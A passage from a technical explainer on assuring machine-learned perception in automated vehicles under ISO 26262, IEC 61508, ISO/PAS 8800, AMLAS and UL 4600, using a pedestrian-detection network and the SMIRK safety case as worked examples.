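The first rule could solve much of the problem in the example. If programmed obstacle detection is good enough to prevent collisions, the pedestrian network no longer has to be the only protection. But the obstacle detection would also make the vehicle brake for a drifting plastic bag, and preventing needless braking is itself an ASIL C requirement.

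Salay and Czarnecki do not grade the new requirements by ASIL, so teams working to ASIL A and ASIL D would receive the same list. They also did not compare the errors of a component developed with these measures and one developed without them. The proposals look sensible, but there is no more evidence linking them to a failure rate than there was for the original methods.

### Code review

Suppose the braking software contains the condition "brake if confidence is above 0.6 and the person is in the vehicle's path". A reviewer can ask why the threshold is 0.6, and has a good chance of noticing if the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and".

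A reviewer cannot check trained parameters the way they would check source code. Changing one parameter from 0.0312 to 0.0297 might have no effect, or it might contribute to a missed pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore consider source code review inapplicable to deep networks.

Salay and Czarnecki are a little more hopeful, because people know a lot about pedestrians even if they can't write a specification. A reviewer who could follow how a network reaches its output might spot "bad logic". One approach highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a detection. If the network reports a person but the highlighted area is mainly the white stripes of the crossing, the reviewer can object that a person might cross elsewhere, and the team can test the network on streets without stripes.

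An explanation of a network's output has to reflect the network's actual calculation. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish this from a learned justification, which describes how a person might defend the output. A justification such as "this is a pedestrian because it has legs" could accompany a detection that depended entirely on stripes in the image, so it can't support a safety claim.

Even an accurate explanation of a network's output usually covers only one image. Reviewing a thousand explanations is closer to inspecting a thousand test results than to reviewing a program, because a line of code applies to every input that reaches it. The review can reveal a systematic flaw in the network, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

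### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. ISO 26262 lists three forms. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the braking rule above, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition with only that condition false.

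A gap in code coverage shows engineers which code the tests haven't run. For example, if no test has run the branch for a failed camera, an engineer can read that branch and write the missing test. Full coverage still doesn't prove that a program is correct.

The code that runs a neural network has few branches, so running it on one picture of an empty street could execute nearly every statement. A team could therefore reach almost complete statement coverage without testing the network on any pictures of pedestrians.

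Neuron coverage is an attempt to find an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks. A neuron is a small calculating unit that combines several inputs into one number, and a network may contain millions. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. An input activates a neuron when it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. If a network has 10,000 neurons and the test set activates 9,200 of them, its neuron coverage is 92 percent. Raising the threshold would lower that figure even with the same network and tests.

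Tests with high coverage can also miss the dangerous case. If one neuron responds to darkness and another to dark clothing, a person in a white coat at night activates the first, and a person in a black coat at noon activates the second. Both neurons then count as covered, but nobody has tested a black coat at night. Real neurons rarely have such clear meanings, so when one stays inactive, an engineer usually can't tell what kind of image is missing.

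Salay and Czarnecki suggest neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC as possible substitutes but do not test them. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested neuron coverage by changing existing methods for generating images that fool a network so that they also raised coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, images that were less natural, and wrong answers concentrated in fewer categories.

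These results are a good reason not to set a target such as "95 percent neuron coverage at ASIL D". Neuron activity may still help find errors. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign network, for example, failed on nearly all the synthetic images designed to trigger unusual combinations of activity. Neither experiment graded errors by the harm they could cause on a road, so whether neuron coverage finds dangerous errors remains largely untested. In the example, the team could search for unusual activity to get ideas for new tests, then check which of the resulting scenes could really occur.

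### Requirements-based testing

In a requirements-based test, engineers derive an input and its correct result from the specification. This method carries over to learned components better than the other two because it doesn't depend on how the component works inside. If a network must report people within 30 metres, for example, the team can test it with someone standing at 29, 30 and 31 metres.

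Salay and Czarnecki show that a team can write more requirements than it might expect. Some describe how the output should respond to a change in the input. If the team shifts an image 20 pixels to the right, the box around a pedestrian should move with it. If the team adds light rain, the box should stay where it is. These tests work on unlabelled images because they only compare two outputs. But a network that misses a pedestrian both before and after the change will pass, because its two outputs are consistent.

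Other requirements state facts about pedestrians, and these need checking too. Salay and Czarnecki use the rule that a pedestrian is less than eight feet (2.44 metres) tall, while the 2017 paper uses nine feet. A tall adult with a small child on their shoulders can exceed eight feet in combined height, so a filter that enforced the eight-foot limit could delete a correct detection of two people.

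Defining a pedestrian in terms of body parts is also difficult. "An object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs" leaves out someone whose legs are behind a parked car, and a computer still has to recognise a head. The specification replaces one concept that nobody can fully define with several others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

Test failures also mean something different for a network. Under ISO 26262, every failed test of conventional software is serious at every ASIL, because developers can correct an error once they know about it. If the example's network misses 6 percent of 10,000 test pedestrians, the team has 600 failures. Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a different network even with the same training data. The team therefore can't simply mark the 600 failures as fixed one by one.

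A passed test may also be misleading. The National Academies describe a system that learned to distinguish bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It would pass every test with a bear in snow, but those passes would be little evidence of how it would handle a bear on grass. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want teams to investigate passes as well as failures, but this again depends on being able to interpret the network.

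### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 also grades techniques by level, in Part 3, and artificial intelligence has its own entry. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the ratings in the current edition, from 2010:

| SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

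"Not recommended" falls short of a ban. Developers who use the technique anyway have to explain why and agree the reasons with the assessor.

As Braband and Schäbe pointed out, this row covers only the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults, though people often quote it as a verdict on machine learning in general. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears among the techniques for designing a software architecture, beside other ways of detecting and handling faults. An example would be software that detects a failed sensor and determines on its own how the vehicle should continue.

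The pedestrian network doesn't do this, so the row doesn't apply to it. The network still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3, including the requirements to specify and verify software, and that is the greater obstacle. The term "artificial intelligence" is also very broad. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that standard verification techniques mostly suit software based on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, but not machine-learned software. A single rating for both would be hard to justify.

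The 2010 entry still applies because, as of early October 2026, the forthcoming third edition has not replaced the 2010 text. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 is due to close on 13 November 2026, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) gives 2027 as the expected year for the main parts to become official.

The new edition borrows the technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the scope of Part 1 treats artificial intelligence. The draft wording published by the British standards body BSI applies Part 1 to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not provide for applying Part 1 to Class III software. The draft scope of Part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, likewise covers Class I and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440. If the pedestrian network is Class II, its developers would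 need both IEC 61508 and TS 22440. TS 22440 was still in progress in 2026, and the voting and comment period for its part on example applications ended in April, according to IEC.

The future of the fault-correction row is less clear. IEC (2026) does not mention artificial intelligence in its list of changes to Part 3, and the draft circulated by IEC (2025) still has a mandatory annex on selecting techniques. A team should check that annex when the final text appears. The separate guidance on "data driven systems" concerns systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a signalling program loaded with the layout of a particular station, and not training data, as its title could suggest.

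### Ordinary software around the trained parameters

According to the draft of Part 1, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs AI of any class. The software can similarly be separated into learned parts and ordinary code, because much of what people call "the network" is ordinary code.

| Part | A possible mistake | Do conventional methods apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code, which runs the trained network in the vehicle | It reads the red and blue values in the wrong order | Yes |
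| Data pipeline, which prepares images and labels | It shifts every box sideways | Yes for the code, while the labels need dataset countermeasures |
| Training code | It ignores the penalty for missed children | Yes, but correct code can still produce a bad network |
| Trained parameters | They don't enable the network to recognise people in dark raincoats | Black-box testing applies, but most code-based methods do not |

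For the first three rows, the premise is about as strong as it is for any other software. A reviewer can find the swapped colours by comparing the code with the image format, and a test with a plain red image would also reveal them. Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss a neuron whose connections change at random during operation. The cause is an ordinary error in the software that runs the network, although it sounds like a machine-learning fault.

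The example's team should therefore apply all the ASIL D methods to the inference code. The pipeline and training code don't run in the vehicle, but bugs in them can cause errors in the parameters, where they are much harder to find. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to verify such tools against written requirements and, ideally, to have them formally qualified.

The split also changes one of their judgements. They reject back-to-back testing, in which engineers run a design model and the code made from it on the same inputs and compare the results, because a learned component has no such pair. But developers often convert a trained network to a smaller or faster form before installing it in a vehicle. The team can run 10,000 images through both versions and investigate every box that differs by more than a set tolerance. This would catch a faulty conversion, but if the original network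 misses the person in the dark raincoat, a perfect conversion will also miss her and the test will pass.

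## Judging a claimed level and arguing safety without one

The team in the example can develop the inference code to ASIL D, but ISO 26262 is much less help with the trained parameters. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with this gap. Developers who follow it have to build an assurance argument, which is a set of claims about why their learned component is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

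### Whether ISO/PAS 8800 varies with the ASIL

For malfunctions, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses from Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, according to the certification company UL Solutions. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 with a model of how an error arises. In an example from UL Solutions, which follows the same pattern as the dark raincoat, a training set contains no images of a certain animal. The omission is the root cause, the animal's appearance on the road is the triggering condition, and the network then fails to detect it.

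The third part is the assurance argument. ISO says AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for a standard to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptable, so it offers principles for writing "a project-specific assurance argument".

ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so a network's ASIL comes from ISO 26262. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by BSI, quotes the requirements for four phases of the work. Two of these requirements can be stricter for a network at ASIL D than for one at ASIL A. Developers must meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary systematic faults, and they must derive test cases with a suitable combination of methods from Part 6 of that standard. The other requirements Hawkins quotes, including all those on data, do not depend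 on the ASIL.

CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) says more directly that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL. However, CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, uses the specification and was not speaking for ISO, and Hawkins leaves some requirements out of his example. So although the evidence suggests that the AI-specific demands are the same for every ASIL, a team whose plan depends on this should check every clause. It should also check the edition, because ISO now lists the specification as "to be revised".

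*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that, before the safety argument starts, someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this hasn't happened for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. The problem is probably smaller for simpler functions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and finds the two documents sufficient for a system without complex sensors.

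### The traffic-sign example

Hawkins applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. Each phase ends with documents or other results, called work products, which become evidence in the argument.

| Phase | Main work products | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of possible inputs, safety requirements, known insufficiencies | Detect a stop sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
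| Design | Architecture, development process, finished component | A standard object detector that starts from a network trained for a lorry |
| Data | Dataset lifecycle, dataset requirements, safety analyses | About 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign |
| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | A score of at least 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5 |

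An assessor can follow the chain row by row and see where it is weak. The first weak point is the 95 percent requirement. Hawkins says that an analysis in line with ISO 26262 sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and that the requirement follows from this number, the frame rate and the braking distance. But he gives neither the number nor the calculation, so a reader can't tell whether 95 percent is strict enough.

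The next step replaces three safety requirements, on missed signs, false signs and position, with a single score called mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Hawkins warns that developers have to justify this threshold against all three requirements. This matters because two networks can have the same score even if one misses more signs and the other detects more that aren't there.

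The data requirements have gaps of their own:

- Every box must contain the whole sign. A box twice as wide as the sign meets this requirement, so it would not have prevented the loose boxes in the pedestrian data.
- The data must cover every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering all of them for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection, although some combinations may not be viable.
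- The signs must be ones found on UK roads, with equal numbers of each. The developers removed German signs that don't apply in the UK, but removing images can't supply British signs that German roads lack.

The verification result also doesn't show whether the network handles fog well enough. The network must keep its score in every level of fog from none to high, and Hawkins wants it to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. It keeps its score up to a haze strength of 0.5, but the example doesn't relate 0.5 to "high" fog or compare the network with a driver. Hawkins says that after such a result, the developers could ask the vehicle team to restrict the system to a certain level of fog.

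Hawkins presents this as one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, so these gaps are not failures of the specification. An argument is useful because it lets readers find such gaps, which nobody could have done if he had reported only that the network was "developed in accordance with ISO/PAS 8800".

### Proposals to replace the tables

Safety engineers already use assurance cases alongside levels for conventional systems, and some researchers want to rely on them more heavily for learned components. The ExamAI project proposed that developers choose measures to suit their own system and then argue that those measures are sufficient, rather than follow new tables of techniques for AI. This leaves less to prove, because the developers of the pedestrian network only have to show that their measures work for that network on those streets.

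AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows developers how to build such an argument. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe it, the work has six stages:

1. Define what the learned component does in the system and which safety requirements apply to it.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can test on the model.
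3. Write the data requirements, then create separate development, internal test and verification data.
4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage of AMLAS has a template for its part of the argument, and the full process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items. Hawkins led the work on AMLAS, which is why his BSI example looks so similar. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the main limitation of AMLAS is that it concentrates on development. A team needs another plan for what happens on the road, such as electric scooters appearing after the network is finished.

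UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies the same idea to the whole autonomous vehicle. The developer writes a safety case, and the standard provides long lists of topics that the case must either cover or justify leaving out. These lists could help the team find faults that nobody on it has thought of, such as the missing handcycle. UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep measuring whether the assumptions in their argument hold once the vehicle is in service. Neither AMLAS nor UL 4600 sets an acceptable miss rate for pedestrians, so developers still have to choose and defend one.

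### SMIRK: a published safety case

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that they built to run in a simulator. They published the software, the safety case and 185 gigabytes of labelled images. SMIRK does a similar job to the example vehicle, but it assists a driver on rural roads.

A radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A neural network then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not, using the part of the camera image that shows it. A further check, which the developers call a safety cage, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image, the car brakes as hard as it can.

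Borg and colleagues found the same two hazards as in the example, but the presence of a driver reverses their priority. They judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking almost uncontrollable. They give no ASIL for either hazard. If the situations were equally common, the missed pedestrian could be S3, E4 and C1, which is ASIL B, while needless braking could be S2, E4 and C3, which is ASIL C. A developer who reused SMIRK's priorities in a driverless vehicle would prioritize the wrong hazard.

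The network has six performance requirements:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 93 percent within 80 metres |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7 percent within 50 metres |
| False detections | At most 0.1 percent per image within 80 metres |
| Runs of five images | In 99 percent of runs, no pedestrian missed in more than one image |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second |

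The fourth requirement is stricter than the second. If misses in different images were independent, a network that missed 7 percent of pedestrians per image would miss a pedestrian at least twice in about 4 percent of runs, and it would have to lower its miss rate to about 3.3 percent to pass. But if the misses cluster on a few people whom the network never detects, it could pass even though 1 in 100 pedestrians is missed in every image. That might be tolerable when an attentive driver brakes first, but it is 10,000 times the SIL 1 limit for the example vehicle.

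The team wrote a specification of the data requirements and the method for generating the images. Reviewers from several organisations formally inspected this document and the system requirements, reading them separately before meeting to compare findings. The team used the overlap between those findings to estimate how many problems the reviewers had missed, as in the earlier example of two people checking labels.

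The tests ran a regular grid of scenarios in the simulator, each with a different combination of chosen values. Borg and colleagues considered this a necessary starting point and suggested adding methods that search for collisions. They concluded that their evidence was sufficient for the network within its very limited operational design domain, but warned against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

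That warning is necessary because all the images come from the simulator. Borg and colleagues found that this particularly weakens the negative examples, which are images of things other than pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone has put in it, while a real street has posters, statues and coats on hangers. SMIRK's low limit on false detections is therefore weak evidence about needless braking outside the simulator.

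Borg and colleagues also advise the whole team to agree on the formula for choosing the best of several trained networks. The formula has to weigh missed pedestrians against false detections, so whoever writes it is making a safety decision, possibly without noticing.

SMIRK shows that people outside York can complete an AMLAS safety case, and that even a tiny operational design domain requires a large safety case. It provides little evidence that AMLAS makes a vehicle safer, because the team evaluated the safety case through workshops and the journal's peer review, and had no comparable system without a safety case to compare SMIRK with.

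### The defence of a shared scale

Defenders of levels can accept all this and still object to giving them up. Suppose a carmaker wants to buy a pedestrian-detection network. If it writes "ASIL B" in the contract, suppliers can estimate the cost, and an assessor unfamiliar with either company knows roughly what to ask for. If it asks instead for "a convincing safety argument", one supplier may send 34 items and another 12 pages. The carmaker and its supplier will then argue about how much was enough after the carmaker has paid.

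A free-form argument is also easier to fit to whatever evidence the team already has. For example, a team that aims for a night-time miss rate below 3 percent but measures 4 percent could rewrite the claim to exclude heavy rain, which brings the figure down to 2.8 percent. This is good engineering if the vehicle really stops driving in heavy rain, but if it keeps driving, its miss rate is still 4 percent.

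SMIRK shows a milder version of the problem. Borg and colleagues took their 93 percent accuracy figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and report that they validated it empirically. Reusing a published figure is better than inventing one after the test, but without an agreed scale, an illustrative number can become an informal standard that nobody has derived from a risk.

The defence also has a weakness, because a shared scale is useful when the work it requires finds dangerous mistakes, and Salay and Czarnecki found that many of the prescribed methods don't work on trained parameters. Two companies may agree exactly on the effort ASIL B requires and still spend much of it on checks that don't show how the model handles raincoats.

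The team can limit the tuning without bringing the tables back by fixing its thresholds before testing and keeping every earlier version of the argument. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also already requires developers to tell the vehicle team whenever the component meets its requirements for only part of its possible inputs. In the rain example, somebody responsible for the whole vehicle would then have to decide whether it may drive in heavy rain.

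### Using the level to set the required confidence

The two approaches can be combined. The hazard still determines the ASIL, which determines how strong the argument has to be. For the claim that the network detects people at night from 30 metres away, an illustrative scheme might look like this.

| What the level controls | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the miss rate is below its limit | 90 percent | 99 percent |
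| Evidence for each main claim | One strong source | Two sources that don't share data, labels or tools |
| Review | Someone outside the development team | Someone outside the company, with time to look for flaws |
| Unresolved doubts | Listed, with reasons for accepting them | Resolved, or matched by a restriction on the vehicle |

The first row would take surprisingly little testing. To show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the team needs 230 encounters without a miss for 90 percent confidence and 459 for 99 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would multiply either number by ten. But this confidence accounts only for chance variation in the test, not for the possibility that every encounter was on a main road, so the other rows probably matter more.

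CARIAD describes a combined scheme that Volkswagen teams already use. It adds three phases to the development lifecycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Developers test the output of each phase for required properties, such as robustness or interpretability. The scheme follows an idea in IEC 61508 by giving each test method a rigour value, which reflects how effectively the method establishes the property. More effective methods support a higher ASIL.

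A Volkswagen developer credits the scheme with exposing "white spots" in the selection of training data. But CARIAD's description doesn't show how it measured the effectiveness of each method, and the whole scheme depends on those values. Without such evidence, the rigour values would have the same weakness as the tables ExamAI wanted to avoid. The word "achieved" can also mislead. If the hazard is ASIL D and the methods support only ASIL B, the team is two levels short, and the network has not become a B component in any useful sense.

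### What current certificates cover

Companies already advertise certificates that link AI to an ASIL or to ISO/PAS 8800. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 concern how an organisation works.

- MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety company, announced a certificate from the testing company DEKRA for its AI safety development process and called it the world's first under ISO/PAS 8800.
- SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) announced a certificate for the Chinese carmaker's newly established safety processes.
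- TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of the development and research centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker, in August 2026.

These certificates are evidence that a company has procedures for, say, analysing its datasets. They don't establish that a particular dataset contains enough examples of people at night, because the auditors assessed the procedures. SGS also says that its experts helped write ISO/PAS 8800, so they should know it well, but they also have an interest in the value of certificates based on it.

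Other certificates cover hardware. Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, announced that Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs, had received the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, for a block of circuitry that stops anyone from altering or replaying data on a vehicle's internal network. Synopsys also lists the block as ASIL B, with ASIL D for systematic faults. The block can protect a camera image on its way to the pedestrian network, but it does not affect whether the network recognises the person in the image. Brook-Jones (2023), in *aiMotive's aiWare4 Neural Processing Unit achieves ASIL B certification*, reported an ASIL B certificate for the design of a chip that runs neural networks. Any network can run on such a chip, so the certificate is not evidence that a particular network performs well.

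Helm.ai, a supplier of driving software, makes the claim closest to "this network is ASIL B". According to *Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, parts of its camera-based perception software meet ASIL B(D), after an assessment by UL Solutions. The announcement doesn't identify the parts, so they could include the trained network or only the ordinary code around it.

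The claim is also limited because B(D) is only one share of a split ASIL D goal, so the buyer still needs an independent second channel. The certified parts are "safety elements out of context", which suppliers develop before they know the vehicle, using assumptions that the buyer must check against the safety manual. Although the announcement's headline mentions Level 3, the certificate covers only Level 2+ systems, in which a driver still supervises, and the example vehicle has no driver.

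None of these announcements identifies a trained model as having received an ASIL. A private assessment may have done so, but a buyer can't assume that from the headline.

### What practitioners and the nuclear study report

In the talk *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025), O'Brien, an engineer at the certification company exida, calls ISO/PAS 8800 open ended. Companies can develop their own techniques, but O'Brien says there is no agreement yet on how to meet the requirements or show that the AI risk has become acceptable. Two certifiers could therefore expect different evidence when certifying against the standard. O'Brien recommends finding the factors in the data that most affect the network's behaviour, then checking that the training data, the test data and the actual use all stay within the same range.

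Others see this openness as a strength. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) recommends the specification as an interim solution for other industries that lack their own guidance. One of the speakers, Laure Millet, also helped to develop AI-SIL, so supporting safety arguments doesn't necessarily mean opposing levels.

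Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, takes a more cautious view. It starts from the regulator's usual two-part justification for computer systems, in which the developer shows that it followed good practice and independent assessors examine and test the result.

Adelard finds problems with both parts. Good practice for AI is hard to define and may soon be out of date. Even if suitable standards existed, following them might bring limited benefit for most machine-learning models, because the usual steps for preventing and removing faults have no clear equivalent. Independent assessors can do little with the trained model except test it from the outside, and Adelard considers testing alone very unlikely to provide the necessary confidence.

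A buyer should therefore give less weight to a process certificate. A good process is fairly direct evidence about conventional software, but Adelard's reasoning suggests that it is weaker evidence about a trained model. Adelard still expects developers to follow a clear lifecycle and strictly control versions of the data and the model, so a missing process remains a bad sign. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, including what happens when the component is wrong. In the example, that means starting with the braking, the lidar and the speed limit, then asking how much the vehicle needs from the network.

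### Questions for the claim "this network is ASIL B"

Suppose a supplier offers the example's team a pedestrian network with this label. The assessor can ask the following.

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part is ASIL B? | The chip and the inference code, with a separate argument for the trained parameters | "The whole AI stack" |
| Which hazard led to the B? | The safety goal, its three ratings and any split, such as B(D) | "B is what customers ask for" |
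| Which vehicle does the claim assume? | Speeds, light, weather and the driver's role | "Any vehicle from Level 2 to Level 4" |
| What replaced the methods that don't work on trained parameters? | A substitute for each one, with evidence of the errors it finds | "We reached 95 percent neuron coverage" |
| What is missing from the data? | Known gaps and the restrictions that follow from them | "We have 50 million images" |
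| How often does it miss people? | A rate for each condition, counted by encounter, with limits fixed before the test | One average score |
| Who tried to prove the argument wrong? | An independent assessor, the objections and what changed as a result | A certificate number |
| What happens after retraining? | The tests to repeat and the person who must approve the new version | "The certificate still applies" |

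The answer to the second question may be enough to reject the network. If the ASIL B rating comes from splitting the ASIL D goal between the camera and the lidar, it covers only missed pedestrians, and the network still has to meet ASIL C for needless braking. A network built only to ASIL B would then be unsuitable for this vehicle, however well the supplier did the work.

A supplier might answer the first question by saying that it knows of no accepted way to assign an ASIL to the parameters, and that its argument was written to address risk at level B. Even if it sounds disappointing, this answer is more useful than a confident claim about the entire network, because the assessor then knows to spend most of the time on the argument.

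The last question matters because, as Adelard points out, a change made to correct one error affects the model's behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce other errors. A supplier that retrains with 500 added images of people in raincoats should therefore repeat the daytime tests as well as the wet-weather ones.

A supplier can easily prepare answers to all eight questions, so the assessor should also pick one real failure and follow it through the records. For example, the test results may show that the network missed a man in a dark raincoat at 25 metres. The assessor can ask to see where the supplier recorded the miss, which known insufficiency it belongs to, who told the vehicle team, and what that team did about it. The team might have made the vehicle drive more slowly on wet nights, or found that the lidar detected the man in the same scene. If the record stops at the test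 report, there is no evidence that anyone acted to protect pedestrians after the supplier found the problem.
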